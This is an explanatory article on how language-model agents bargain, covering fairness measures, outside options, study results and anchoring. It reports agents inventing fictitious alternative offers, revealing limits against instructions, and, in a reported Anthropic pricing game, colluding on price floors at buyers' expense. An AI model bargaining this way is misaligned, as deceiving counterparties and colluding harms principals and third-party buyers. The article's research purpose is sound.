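# Negotiation between cooperative language-model agents: fair outcomes, anchoring and exploitation by adversarial opponents

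## How language models bargain and how a fair deal is measured

In a negotiation between language-model agents, a computer program bargains for each side. Each program is built on a large language model, which has learned from a great deal of text to write plausible continuations of whatever text it receives. The model becomes an agent when the surrounding software carries out its output as actions, such as sending an offer, accepting one or ending the talks. The person or organisation for whom an agent bargains is its principal. The two principals might be a manufacturer and its parts supplier, or the buyer and seller of a used bicycle. The principals write the instructions, and the agents exchange messages until they agree on terms or end the talks without a deal.

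In April 2025 Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol, a common standard that lets one organisation's agent find another's, give it tasks and negotiate with it. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) point out in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* that the standard covers how messages travel but does not address whether the resulting deals are efficient or fair. Checking whether a deal is fair requires a definition of fairness, and economists have more than one.

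### What the two agents exchange

The negotiation games in *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) illustrate how language models bargain. Each agent receives a description of the situation (a landlord and a tenant negotiating a rental agreement, for instance), the rules, and a payoff table listing the points it earns for each possible outcome. Neither agent sees the other's table. The agents take turns, each writing a private note to itself and then a public message to the other side. Play stops once both agents have used a fixed agreement phrase, or after ten rounds. If any issue is still open at that point, both sides score zero.

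Free conversation makes such games hard to score. If one agent writes that something near $80 could work, that may be an offer, a hint or a remark about the market, and nobody can compute either side's gain without deciding which. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, remove the ambiguity by giving the agents separate commands for binding offers and for talk, so that only a formal offer can become a deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of a buyer and a seller in a supply chain, also lets the agents send ordinary messages alongside formal offers. In that study, only the buyer knows the state of its demand, and the seller initially treats each possible state as equally likely. Albayaydh and Zhao limit the formal moves in a bargaining session to an offer, an acceptance, and a rejection that ends the talks.

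*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models the same structure as a mathematical game. Each party's private side is the worst price it would accept, the value of its alternative to a deal, its urgency, and its stance, which may be conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. The public side is the protocol, which sets who moves first, which moves are allowed, what each party can see, and when the game ends. In the paper's price game, an agent cannot accept before the other side has made an offer, and it cannot take back a concession.

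### A price between $60 and $100

Suppose an item costs a seller $60 and is worth $100 to a buyer. These are their reservation prices, the worst price each would accept rather than walk away. Any price from $60 to $100 leaves both sides at least as well off as no deal, and this interval is called the bargaining range, or zone of possible agreement (ZOPA). At a price p, the seller gains p − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − p. The total gain, which economists call the surplus, is therefore $40 whatever the price, and the price only determines how they split it. At $72, the seller gets $12, or 30 per cent of the surplus, and the buyer gets $28. At $80, the midpoint, each gets $20.

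*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a house sale with the same structure but larger numbers. The seller privately values the house at $225,000 and the buyer values it at $235,000, so the midpoint is $230,000. Both sides also see an asking price of $240,000, which is more than the buyer should pay.

Sometimes no price suits both parties. If the seller's cost were $110, for example, the right result would be no deal. An agent that signs anyway violates what economists call individual rationality, the rule that a party never accepts a price beyond its own reservation price. In Bergemann and colleagues' formal model, a deal that breaks this rule has a value of minus infinity, so no amount of goodwill or later profit can make up for it.

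The example is harder than it looks because each agent knows only one of the two reservation prices. The buyer's agent knows $100 and the seller's agent knows $60, so neither can work out that the midpoint is $80. When an agent proposes to meet in the middle, it can only mean the midpoint of the current offers, which is $85 if the offers are $95 and $75. This is one way that anchoring, the pull of an opening offer on the final terms, can affect a deal. A researcher who set both reservation prices can grade the deal afterwards, but outside the laboratory usually nobody can. If the seller's cost was $75 instead of $60, a sale at $80 gives the seller $5 and the buyer $20, but the price would still look balanced to someone who didn't know the cost.

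### Three ideas of a fair price

The simplest idea of fairness is that both sides should gain the same amount, which in the example means $20 each and a price of $80. The survey by Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, lists this as the egalitarian rule, which selects the largest equal gain both parties can have, measured from what each would have without a deal. The rule needs a common unit, and dollars work if a dollar means roughly the same to both sides. When it doesn't, as perhaps when a hospital buys from a multinational, someone has to decide whether equal dollar amounts are equal gains, and the rule provides no way to do that.

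Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, took a different road. He did not begin with equality. He wrote down conditions that any reasonable solution should meet and asked which solution meets them all. Kıbrıs gives the conditions in their modern form:

- There is no other available outcome that would make one party better off without hurting the other.
- If the two parties' positions are mirror images, they gain equally.
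- Changing the units in which one party's satisfaction is expressed changes nothing about the deal.
- If the parties would choose some deal from a long list of options, they would still choose it after losing options they had not picked.

The only rule that satisfies all four is to choose the outcome that maximises the product of the two parties' gains. In the price example, the product is (p − 60)(100 − p), which expands to −p² + 160p − 6000. Its slope, 160 − 2p, is zero at p = 80, so the Nash bargaining solution is also $80. The product there is 20 × 20 = 400, compared with 10 × 30 = 300 at $70 and 30 × 10 = 300 at $90.

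The two methods agree because, as Nash observed, his solution gives both parties the same money profit when money measures their satisfaction. The methods give different results once the parties feel differently about risk. Suppose the seller's satisfaction grows in proportion to its dollars, while the buyer's grows with the square root of its dollars, which is a standard way to describe someone who prefers a small sure gain to a gamble for a large one. The product to maximise is then (p − 60) × √(100 − p), which peaks at a price of about $86.67. The cautious buyer gains $13.33 and the seller $26.67. Kıbrıs notes the general result that under the Nash rule, a party does better when its opponent is more afraid of risk.

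The Nash bargaining solution gives a bargainer less for being risk-averse, so its fairness is open to question. The answer depends partly on whether the rule is read as a forecast of what two rational bargainers would agree on or as advice that an arbitrator might impose, a distinction Kıbrıs makes. Nash was mostly forecasting, although he did speak of "fair bargains", and he assumed equally skilled bargainers who know each other's preferences completely. Language-model agents with hidden reservation prices lack that knowledge, so there's no particular reason to expect them to agree on the Nash price. An outside evaluator can still compute it and use it as a yardstick.

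The Nash solution also depends on treating the parties as equals. Without that symmetry condition, each side's gain can be given an exponent that represents its bargaining power. If the seller has a weight of three quarters and the buyer one quarter, the solution moves to $90. Any price strictly between $60 and $100 is the solution for some choice of weights, so it is worth checking which weights were used when a lopsided deal is described as Nash-optimal.

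The remaining idea of fairness concerns how the parties reached the price. A fair procedure gives both sides the same moves, the same chance to speak first, comparable information, and some protection against lies. Neither of the two rules above depends on any of this. Kıbrıs calls this a point of criticism of the whole approach, because two negotiations with the same possible payoffs get the same solution, however else they differ. If the buyer obtained a price of $80 by inventing a rival supplier, the price would still pass the equal-gains and Nash tests, though it would fail any sensible test of procedure.

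Conversely, a fair procedure can produce an unequal outcome. If the buyer and seller agree to toss a coin to set the price at either $60 or $100, each gains $20 on average, but one of them ends up with the entire $40. Nash explicitly allowed for such agreements and remarked that the fair bargain might be a random draw for who gains.

The rules of a negotiation can determine the price. If only the seller can make offers and the buyer can only accept or reject them, a rational seller asks for very nearly $100. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, note that such rules give the proposer all the bargaining power, and they leave them out of their survey as a poor fit for what people usually mean by bargaining. When equally patient parties alternate offers and the wait between offers becomes negligible, the predicted split is equal. Davidson and colleagues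 have each agent play both sides of every game and both starting positions, then average the results to cancel out any advantage from a role or from speaking first. This makes the comparison between agents fair, but it doesn't remove those advantages from the individual negotiations a principal sends an agent into.

### When the buyer can walk away to something

So far a failed negotiation has left both sides with nothing. Now suppose another seller offers the buyer the same item for $90. Walking away is then worth $10 to the buyer. Economists call such an alternative an outside option, and negotiation manuals call it a BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement).

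The buyer will no longer pay more than $90, so the bargaining range shrinks to $60–$90 and the surplus from dealing with this seller falls to $30. The Nash product must now subtract the $10 the buyer could gain elsewhere, which makes it (p − 60)(100 − p − 10), or (p − 60)(90 − p), and it is largest at a price of $75.

| Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain over nothing | Product, no outside option | Product, $10 outside option |
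|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | 10 | 30 | 300 | 200 |
| $75 | 15 | 25 | 375 | 225 |
| $80 | 20 | 20 | 400 | 200 |
| $85 | 25 | 15 | 375 | 125 |
| $90 | 30 | 10 | 300 | 0 |

At $75, the buyer gains $25 compared with buying nothing, and the seller gains $15. The buyer could have gained $10 elsewhere, so the deal itself adds $15 for each. The equal split is $75 if we first subtract that $10 and $80 if we don't. People who disagree about a fair price often disagree about what to subtract.

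A serious objection to $75 is that the buyer's threat to leave over $80 isn't credible, because at $80 the buyer gains $20, twice the $10 it would gain from the rival seller. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compares two ways of treating an outside option. The conventional method uses the option as the disagreement payoff in the Nash formula. A strategic analysis of the bargaining game predicts that the option makes no difference unless the bargainer would really take it, so with two patient parties the price stays at $80. The option would start to matter if the rival asked less than $80. If the rival asked $75, the strategic analysis predicts that the seller would match that price, while the formula would split the remaining gain and give $67.50.

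The right answer depends on what pushes the parties to settle. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) analyses two versions of alternating offers. In one, the parties settle because they prefer an earlier deal, and in the other because the talks may collapse. Both versions lead to the Nash solution in the limit if the disagreement point is chosen correctly for each. If a collapse would leave the buyer to deal with the rival seller, the $10 counts as the buyer's disagreement payoff and the price is $75. If the only pressure is impatience and the buyer may leave at any time, the $10 just sets a minimum for the buyer's gain. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by setting both outside options to zero. Real principals' outside options will rarely both be zero, so an agent needs to know which situation it is in before it can tell a fair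 price from a poor one.

### Fair deals that waste value

In the price example, every deal inside the range creates the same $40, so the only way to waste value is to miss the deal, and scoring has to account for that. Zhang and colleagues compute an agent's average share of the surplus as its rate of agreement multiplied by its share in the deals it closes. An agent that takes 70 per cent of the surplus but closes only half its feasible deals averages 35 per cent, less than the 50 per cent averaged by an agent that always closes and takes half. The calculation covers only cases in which a deal was feasible, and they count deals made in the other cases separately, as errors.

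An agreement over two issues can give both sides equal value and still be wasteful. Suppose agents A and B negotiate over delivery time and warranty length. Getting its way completely is worth 7 points to A on delivery time and 3 on warranty length, while for B the values are 3 and 7. If they split each issue evenly, each gets 3.5 + 1.5 = 5 points. If A gets its way on delivery time and B on warranty length, each gets 7. Both deals are equal, but splitting each issue wastes 4 of the 14 available points.

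Equality by itself can't tell these two deals apart. The Nash product can, since 7 × 7 = 49 beats 5 × 5 = 25, and so can the egalitarian rule in its full form, which looks for the largest equal gain. The opposite failure is possible too. If A takes everything, it has 10 points and B has none, and no change could help B without costing A something. Economists call such an outcome Pareto optimal. It is efficient in that narrow sense and about as unfair as a deal can be, and the total is also only 10. (Studies that measure efficiency by the sum of the gains would mark it down; a study that checks only for Pareto optimality would not.)

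Davidson and colleagues call a game integrative when the two sides give the issues different weights, as A and B do here, and non-integrative when both have the same priorities. Each issue in an integrative game can still be distributive, meaning that one side's gain on it is the other's loss, but both sides can do better by trading one issue against the other. Albayaydh and Zhao designed one of their test tasks so that the fair-looking outcome would not be the efficient one. Two agents divide 100 units each of two goods, and each agent values a different good at 2 points a unit and the other at 1. An even split of both goods yields 300 points in total, against 400 if each agent takes the good it prefers. To find the better deal, an agent has to learn what the other side values, but in most of these games the other side's payoff table is secret. Two agents can therefore split every issue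 evenly without noticing that a better deal was available.

### Self-play, cross-play and what "cooperative" means

The outcome of a negotiation depends on the opponent as well as the rules. In self-play, a model negotiates against a copy of itself, with the same kind of instructions on both sides. In cross-play, the two agents differ, either because they run on different models or because their principals have told them to behave differently. Under these definitions, a model bargaining against a copy instructed to be ruthless is in cross-play, though some writers use "self-play" for any game between copies. Self-play is convenient because it needs only one model, but it does not measure exploitability, which is how much an agent would lose to an opponent that plays the best reply to it.

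The word "cooperative" causes more trouble, because people use it for at least three properties of an agent that need not go together. (In "cooperative game theory", the branch to which Nash's 1950 article belongs, it means something else again: the theory leaves the bargaining procedure out of the model. It has no bearing on whether anyone is being nice.)

Training can make an agent cooperative before its principal gives it any instructions. Developers commonly tune their models on human ratings of answers, and Albayaydh and Zhao review research which found that this tuning can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whoever the model is talking to. They suggest that sycophancy may lead a broadly agreeable model to concede too early, though they offer this only as a possible explanation. Bergemann and colleagues likewise see training that rewards fluency and agreeableness as a poor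 match for the demands of strategic negotiation.

An agent can also be cooperative because its prompt tells it to be. In one of their conditions, Albayaydh and Zhao prompt the agents to "negotiate a division you both find acceptable". Davidson and colleagues instead give each agent the goal of maximising its own payoff. The same model can receive either prompt, and a model that training has made agreeable may be told to drive a hard bargain. How it then behaves has to be tested.

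Finally, an agent can be cooperative by objective, meaning that its objective includes the other side's gain or gives credit for agreement as such. Suppose the seller's agent in the price example maximises the sum of both gains, which Kıbrıs lists as the utilitarian rule. The sum is $40 at every price in the range, so the agent has no reason to prefer $80 to $61. If the buyer's gain gets half weight, the agent maximises (p − 60) + ½(100 − p), which still rises with the price, so it prefers $100 to $80, though less strongly than if it ignored the buyer's gain. An agent that maximises the product of the gains aims at $80, if it can work out where $80 is. If the objective adds a bonus worth $5 for reaching any agreement, the seller's agent gains by its own measure even at $56, which is below its principal's cost, unless a hard limit stops it.

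## What happens when two cooperative agents bargain

When a deal is possible, two agents running on the same language model nearly always reach one. How they divide the surplus varies far more. In one well-controlled experiment, the average price came close to the midpoint. In another, with different models and instructions, the buyer usually took most or all of the surplus.

### An average close to the midpoint

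In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (July 2024) had two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a large Google model now several generations old, bargain over a single item. The seller moved first, and the two took turns making offers, accepting, rejecting or leaving. Before each move, the agent wrote down its strategy, which the software hid from the other agent. The researchers used ten possible costs for the seller and ten possible values for the buyer, from $1,000 to $1,900, and ran ten negotiations for each of the 100 combinations. Each agent knew its own figure, which economists call its type, and nothing about the other's.

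Any cooperativeness these agents had came from their training, not their instructions. The instructions described them as "strategic, aggressive, patient, and completely rational" and told them to hide their limits and to keep bargaining after an acceptable offer if a better one seemed possible.

The agents traded in 91.8 per cent of the cases where the buyer valued the item above the seller's cost, and captured 92.7 per cent of the available gains. When the cost was higher than the value, so that no deal made sense, they still made one about 5 per cent of the time. Deng and colleagues compare the first result with a theorem by Blumrosen and Mizrahi, which caps efficiency at about 74 per cent in related models. Such caps exist because parties who hide their limits have a reason to overstate their positions, which prevents some good deals.

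The comparison somewhat favors the agents. The theorem assumes perfectly rational bargainers who hold probabilistic beliefs about each other's limits, and Deng and colleagues call the two settings "not directly comparable". A high rate of trade could also reflect a readiness to concede rather than skill, since an agent that gives way where a rational bargainer would hold out will close more deals.

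The price measure needs some care too. For a price p, a cost c and a value v, the researchers computed (p − c)/(v − c) − ½, which is the seller's share of the surplus minus one half. The average was about 8.7 per cent. In the example with a range of $60 to $100, that is 8.7 per cent of the $40 surplus, or about $3.50. A positive figure favours the seller, so the equivalent price is roughly $83.50, with $23.50 for the seller and $16.50 for the buyer. (The paper also describes prices as within 8.7 per cent of the fair price, but 8.7 per cent of $80 would be about $7, twice as much.)

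Individual deals can be far from the midpoint even when their average is near it. Deng and colleagues print sample negotiations between a seller whose cost is $1,000 and a buyer who values the item at $1,100. One ended at $1,100, which gave the seller the whole gain from the trade, and another at $1,000, which gave it all to the buyer. The average of these two prices is exactly the midpoint. We can't tell from these illustrations how common such extremes were, but the published averages don't rule them out.

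### What moving first was worth

When the agents did not know each other's limits, Deng and colleagues saw no strong advantage for the seller, who always moved first. They then told each agent the other's limits, which allowed a comparison with Rubinstein's 1982 theory of alternating offers. In that theory, the split depends on each party's patience, measured by a discount factor δ, the fraction of a deal's value that remains after one round of delay. If both parties have the same δ, the first mover gets 1/(1 + δ) of the surplus. That is half if both are perfectly patient, and two thirds if waiting a round halves the deal's value.

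The researchers described the agents as either patient or busy and keen to close quickly, rather than giving them a discount factor (δ), and inferred δ from the resulting prices. Patient sellers took about 63 per cent of the surplus, which implies a δ of 0.59, and busy sellers took about 78 per cent, which implies 0.28. In the example, these shares correspond to prices of $85.20 and $91.20.

Deng and colleagues attribute the weak first-mover advantage in the private condition to the instruction to be patient. That instruction can't fully explain the result, because the patient agents who knew each other's limits had a similar one and still favoured the seller. The gap between the conditions is also fairly small, at 63 per cent for the seller with public types and about 59 per cent with private ones, over different sets of costs and values. The first mover therefore still had an advantage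 in the private condition, though not a strong one.

### Prices near the seller's floor

The house sale that Shah and colleagues used has a range of $225,000 to $235,000. They ran 100 negotiations for each of four small OpenAI models, with the same model on both sides, and compared the results with human data from an earlier study.

| Bargainers | Median price | Seller's share of surplus | Same share in the $60–$100 example |
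|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | $230,000 | 50% | $80.00 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 35% | $74.00 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 13% | $65.20 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0% | $60.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0% | $60.00 |

Shah and colleagues write that GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini move towards $225,000 regardless of role. Since each model was bargaining with itself, the same model typically won everything as a buyer and nothing as a seller. Conversation didn't cause this, because the medians for these two models stayed at $225,000 when the agents could exchange only numbers. The medians for the other two models fell slightly, to $228,000 and $226,000.

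To describe how the offers moved, Shah and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers: y = d + b tanh(ax − c), where x is the turn and y the offer. Such a curve starts flat, moves quickly for a while and flattens again. The parameter d is the level around which the offers move, b is half the total distance the party travels, a is the pace and c sets when the fast stretch comes. (This c has nothing to do with the seller's cost.) Two summary measures follow:

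- Burstiness is the pace multiplied by the span, after rescaling both to lie between 0 and 1. It is high when a party makes a large concession quickly.
- The Concession-Rigidity Index (CRI) is 1 − 1.32/(|a|T), where T is the number of rounds and 1.32/|a| is the length of the fast stretch. If a party does most of its conceding in 3 of 10 rounds, its CRI is 0.7. If it concedes steadily over 9 of the 10, its CRI is 0.1.

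Humans scored between 0.64 and 0.72 on the CRI, meaning they held firm for most of the talks and then conceded in a burst. Models acting as sellers scored similarly, from 0.56 to 0.74. Models acting as buyers scored much lower, from 0.39 for GPT-4.1-nano down to 0.008 for GPT-4.1-mini. Shah and colleagues interpret these low scores as a sign of over-compliance.

The prices make that interpretation doubtful, because the supposedly over-compliant buyer got the house at the lowest price the seller could accept. A buyer whose offers start around $225,000 and succeed there has almost nothing to concede, which may be all that a flat curve shows. The negotiations also averaged only five or six turns, so four parameters are estimated from a handful of offers. Elsewhere, the paper describes the CRI as the fraction of turns in which a party refuses to move, which may not match the formula. The median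 prices are much better evidence of lopsided bargaining than the curves are.

### Why the two studies disagree

The difference between the two studies' results may well come from the models they used. The first used one large Google model, and the second used four small OpenAI models. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models do not negotiate better, but a comparison among four small models is weak evidence for that.

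*When LLM Agents Negotiate* makes a wider comparison, covering nine models and 9,840 supply-chain negotiations. When its models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer's average share was 50 per cent for Google's models, 40 per cent for OpenAI's and 70 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen models. The pooled average of 53.5 per cent is close to an even split, but it describes none of the three families well. Google's 50 per cent fits the result from Deng and colleagues. OpenAI's 40 per cent conflicts with the house-sale result, where OpenAI's buyers did best. The developer alone therefore can't explain the disagreement, although the two studies used different OpenAI models.

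The instructions probably matter more. In early trials by Deng and colleagues, agents compromised on their limits and sometimes treated the minimum acceptable price as a target. The researchers rewrote the prompt to say repeatedly that the limit was absolute and not a target, and the behaviour nearly disappeared. Shah and colleagues used prompts similar to those that the human bargainers had received. A seller that treats its floor as its target would produce the kind of prices Shah and colleagues observed.

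The agents also had different information. Those in the house sale saw a public asking price of $240,000, details of the house and recent prices of similar homes, while the Gemini agents had no shared reference point. Shah and colleagues also ran versions that varied each side's alternatives and time pressure, and in these the background details made a large difference. When the buyer was in the stronger position, o4-mini's median price was $225,000 without the details. With them it was $235,000, the most the buyer could accept. GPT-4.1-mini settled at $225,000 in all six versions without the details, and between $230,000 and $233,800 with them.

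Neither study varied the model, the prompt and the information separately, so the cause remains unknown. Changing the background description could move the same model from one end of the range to the other, so we can't conclude that these models apply a consistent standard of fair pricing.

### Giving away the limit

A negotiation can also end at a mid-range price even if it went badly for one principal. In the house sale, sellers running on three of the four models often revealed their reservation price early, against their instructions.

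Revealing a price limit can harm the seller, depending on how the buyer's agent uses it. Suppose the seller's agent in the $60–$100 example writes that it cannot go below $60. A buyer's agent that wants an equal split can now offer the midpoint, $80, while one that wants the lowest price will offer $61. The $80 deal is fair, but the price alone would not warn the seller's principal that the same disclosure could lead to a $61 offer from another buyer.

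Deng and colleagues give a rough idea of how much knowing the other side's limit is worth. When both agents were in a hurry and knew both limits, the seller took about 78 per cent of the surplus. When the buyer knew the seller's limit but the seller didn't know the buyer's, they split the surplus about evenly. In the example, not knowing the buyer's limit costs the seller about $11.

Openness can also help. *Talking terms* (Kirshner, Pan and Wu) describes supply-chain experiments in which both people and language models negotiated more effectively when they shared cost data. A later summary, *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behaviour* (Kirshner, Pan and colleagues, 2026), reports the same finding. Two agents that both disclose can find deals that two secretive ones miss, but disclosure causes trouble when only one side does it.

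### Too eager to agree

Kirshner and colleagues had agents play suppliers and retailers who bargained over a wholesale price and an order quantity while demand was uncertain. They formed eight groups, each with three suppliers and three retailers, and compared the results with those from Davis and Hyndman's 2021 experiment with people. The agents mostly behaved like people and relied on simple rules of thumb. But they were more inclined to reach agreement, which made the supply chain more efficient overall and potentially made the division of profit more unequal.

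Kirshner and colleagues attribute this to "the myopic view that any agreement is better than no agreement". This view is correct for the last possible offer, since a seller with a cost of $60 and no other buyer should take $61 over nothing. But if the talks could continue, the seller should compare the $61 with the price another round might bring, and an agent that compares it only with failure will stop too soon. Like Albayaydh and Zhao, Kirshner and colleagues offer training on human feedback as a possible explanation.

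The pattern was clearest when suppliers' costs rose. Margins shrank for both people and agents, but more for the agents, because they accepted less profitable deals. One experiment suggests that telling agents their own costs are higher than they really are can improve the supplier's result, while worsening the retailer's and reducing overall efficiency.

The crudest error an overeager agent makes is to accept a deal beyond its own limit. In one example from Deng and colleagues' study, a buyer with a maximum of $1,100 accepted $1,200 because the price was close enough. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, 98.9 per cent of the negotiations ended in agreement, but the weakest tier of models accepted a contract that lost money for one party in 19.2 per cent of cases, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle tier and zero for the flagship models. Stronger models seem to largely avoid this error.

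Zhang and colleagues tested 13 agents and found that the leading models almost always reached a deal but differed in how much surplus they obtained. Mint's *Anthropic secretly created a Claude-powered marketplace where AI agents bought and sold* reports that in Project Deal, a marketplace trial by the AI developer Anthropic, people with the weaker agent got worse deals and did not seem to notice.

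### The same few tactics

Shah and colleagues also classified the strategies in their transcripts. Humans most often listened actively and probed for what the other side wanted. They used this strategy 30 per cent of the time, while each of the four models used it less than 5 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1-nano set an anchor and conceded gradually half the time, compared with 18 per cent for humans.

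If only the price of a sale is negotiable, asking few questions may do little harm. It does more harm when the parties care about different things, as in the example of delivery time and warranty length, because two agents with the same habits may never ask the questions that would reveal the better trade.

Friendly agents can still be dishonest. The o4-mini agents relied on building rapport, but they also invented an alternative offer in 7 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for humans.

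Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) documents the same lack of variety outside bargaining. In one software project, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate working copies the same name. Agents that behave alike do not necessarily cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a partner but mutual betrayal hurts both, the agents settled on one strategy and all betrayed each other at the same moment, which ruined their scores.

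### Agreement at the buyer's expense

In the cases so far, one of the two principals has borne the losses. Agents can also treat each other fairly while imposing losses on a third party.

Anthropic published its experiments on 13 August 2026. One was a Bertrand pricing game, a standard economic model in which sellers of the same product set prices and customers buy from the cheapest. If all the sellers have the same cost, theory predicts that competition will push the price down to roughly that cost. Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in the game, gave each a wholesale price of 10, and had each maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

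Suppose three sellers each have a cost of $60 and face buyers who value the item at $100. Under strong competition the price falls towards $60, and each buyer gains almost $40. If the sellers instead agree on a floor of $90 and share the customers equally, they each earn $30 a sale. Their agreement passes the equal-gains test, and the Nash product, calculated for the sellers alone, gives no reason to reject it either. Neither calculation includes the buyers, who are each about $30 worse off.

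According to Anthropic, removing the private channel did not restore competition, because the agents used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny. Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than a written agreement, since sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices under perfect competition. The gap between the common price and cost matters more, but Anthropic doesn't report that gap or how much buyers lost. It also doesn't name the models in this game.

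Much simpler software, though, has already learned to keep prices high. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes an experiment in which two copies of a basic learning algorithm competed in a simulated market. Through trial and error, each learned to answer a price cut with a far larger one, and the threat of a price war kept prices high. The algorithms could not discuss a price floor, so a regulator searching their messages would have found no agreement.

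## How opening offers pull the final price

In the $60–$100 example, a seller who opens at $110 is asking for more than the buyer can agree to pay, but the opening can still raise the final price. One possible reason is anchoring, which strictly means that the opening pushes the price further than the information in it justifies. There are at least three other possible reasons, and they call for different responses. A buyer's agent that learns something useful from the opening and adjusts its offer is bargaining sensibly, whereas an anchored agent pays more just because the seller named a large number.

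### Why a first offer can matter without anchoring

Going first can be an advantage even between perfectly rational parties. In Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, the advantage comes from delay, since a deal keeps only a fraction δ of its value after each rejected offer. Suppose the proposer in any round can secure a share x of the surplus. A party that rejects an offer proposes in the next round, so it can expect x then, which is worth δx now. The first proposer must therefore offer δx and can keep the rest, so x = 1 − δx, which gives x = 1/(1 + δ).

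If δ is 0.9, the first proposer gets $21.05 of the $40 surplus and the other party gets $18.95. The price is $81.05 when the seller opens and $78.95 when the buyer does, so opening is worth $2.10. In the model, an exaggerated opening doesn't increase this advantage, because a buyer who heard $110 would reject it and propose $78.95 in the next round, and the seller would lose the benefit of opening.

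Deng and colleagues inferred δ from the prices their Gemini agents reached, but the seller always made the first offer. Buyers who anchored on that offer could have produced the same prices, so the inferred δ may partly reflect anchoring.

An opening offer can also carry information, so a buyer can be right to adjust its target price in response. Suppose the buyer thinks the seller's cost is equally likely to be $40 or $80, and knows that high-cost sellers open at $95 three times as often as low-cost ones. An opening offer of $95 raises the probability of the high cost from one half to three quarters, and the expected cost from $60 to $70. If the buyer aims for the midpoint between the expected cost and its own limit of $100, its target rises from $80 to $85.

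The information in an opening offer may concern the seller's resolve instead of its cost. A seller who opens at $110 may have another buyer waiting or may be willing to let the talks fail, and either would give the buyer a reason to offer more. De Haan and Linde (2022) point out in *Adversarial anchoring in bargaining* that a rational response to signals like these looks the same as anchoring to an outside observer.

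### How concessions carry an opening into the price

The remaining cause is the most mechanical. If both parties habitually move towards each other, the price they agree on depends on their opening offers.

Let the buyer open at b0 and the seller at s0. In each round, the buyer raises its offer by a fraction c_b of the gap between them, and the seller lowers its own by a fraction c_s. The gap that remains is 1 − c_b − c_s times the previous one, so it shrinks towards zero as long as the two fractions add up to less than 1. By the time it closes, the buyer has covered c_b/(c_b + c_s) of the original distance and the seller has covered the rest. The price is therefore

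b0 + (s0 − b0) × c_b/(c_b + c_s) = (c_s·b0 + c_b·s0)/(c_b + c_s).

Neither the seller's cost nor the buyer's value appears in this formula. They matter only as limits that stop a party from going further.

With openings of $65 and $95 and equal rates, the price is $80. If the seller instead opens at $110 and each side still closes a fifth of the gap per round, the offers go from $65 and $110 to $74 and $101, then to $79.40 and $95.60, and eventually meet at $87.50. The higher opening raises the price by $7.50, even though the seller's first two offers are above the buyer's limit.

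The seller can get the same result by conceding more slowly, or combine the two methods. The buyer opens at $65 in every row below.

| Seller's opening | Seller's rate of concession | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $95 | Same as the buyer's | $80.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| $110 | Same as the buyer's | $87.50 | $27.50 | $12.50 |
| $95 | A third of the buyer's | $87.50 | $27.50 | $12.50 |
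| $110 | A third of the buyer's | $98.75 | $38.75 | $1.25 |

Together, the two changes add $18.75 to the price, more than the $15 total from making each change alone. Each extra dollar in the seller's opening offer costs the buyer 50 cents if both sides concede at the same rate, but 75 cents if the seller concedes a third as fast, because the buyer then covers three quarters of the distance. If the slow seller opens at $112, the formula gives a price of $100.25, and a buyer that respects its reservation price will leave.

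The openings of $65 and $95 cancel out because each is $15 from the $80 midpoint. The more extreme pair of $50 and $110 also leads to $80 when the rates are equal. Two agents with similar habits can therefore keep reaching $80 even if openings strongly influence both of them. This influence shows only when one side's opening changes and the other's does not.

A buyer that follows such a rule is not necessarily anchored in the psychological sense, where hearing a number shifts a person's own judgement. Its estimate of the item's value may be sound. The buyer's principal pays the extra $7.50 either way, but correcting that estimate would not help if the fault lies in how the agent concedes.

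An experiment has to remove the other causes before it can attribute a price to anchoring:

| Possible cause | What moves the price | How an experiment can rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| First-mover advantage | Which party proposes first | Have the same party open every time |
| Signalling | What the opening reveals about its sender | Draw the number at random and tell the recipient so |
| Concession habits | How far each party moves in later rounds | Allow only one offer, or measure the first counteroffer |

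### Anchoring in people

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic account of anchoring in 1974. They argued that a person who has just considered a number, even a random one, starts an estimate from it and then adjusts too little. Researchers still dispute this explanation. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports four experiments, with 898 participants in all, that tested for an effect of time on anchoring and could not confirm one. A rival explanation is that a high number brings to mind reasons that support it, so that someone who sees a house listed at $750,000 notices the oak floors and the large garden.

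Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler applied anchoring to bargaining in their 2001 article on first offers. Theirs is one of many experiments in which higher first offers led to higher counteroffers. De Haan and Linde object that the bargaining in these experiments was hypothetical or had no money at stake, and that the recipients may have been responding to information in the offers.

First offers strongly predict outcomes in negotiations between people. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) combined 90 studies with 16,334 participants. Negotiators who moved first did better by 0.42 standard deviations, and those who made ambitious first offers did better than those who made moderate ones by 1.14 standard deviations. The size of the first offer had a correlation of 0.62 with the value of the agreement. In two further experiments with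 2,121 people, the researchers compared several explanations. The effect on counteroffers was best accounted for by the idea that a first offer brings to mind reasons that support it.

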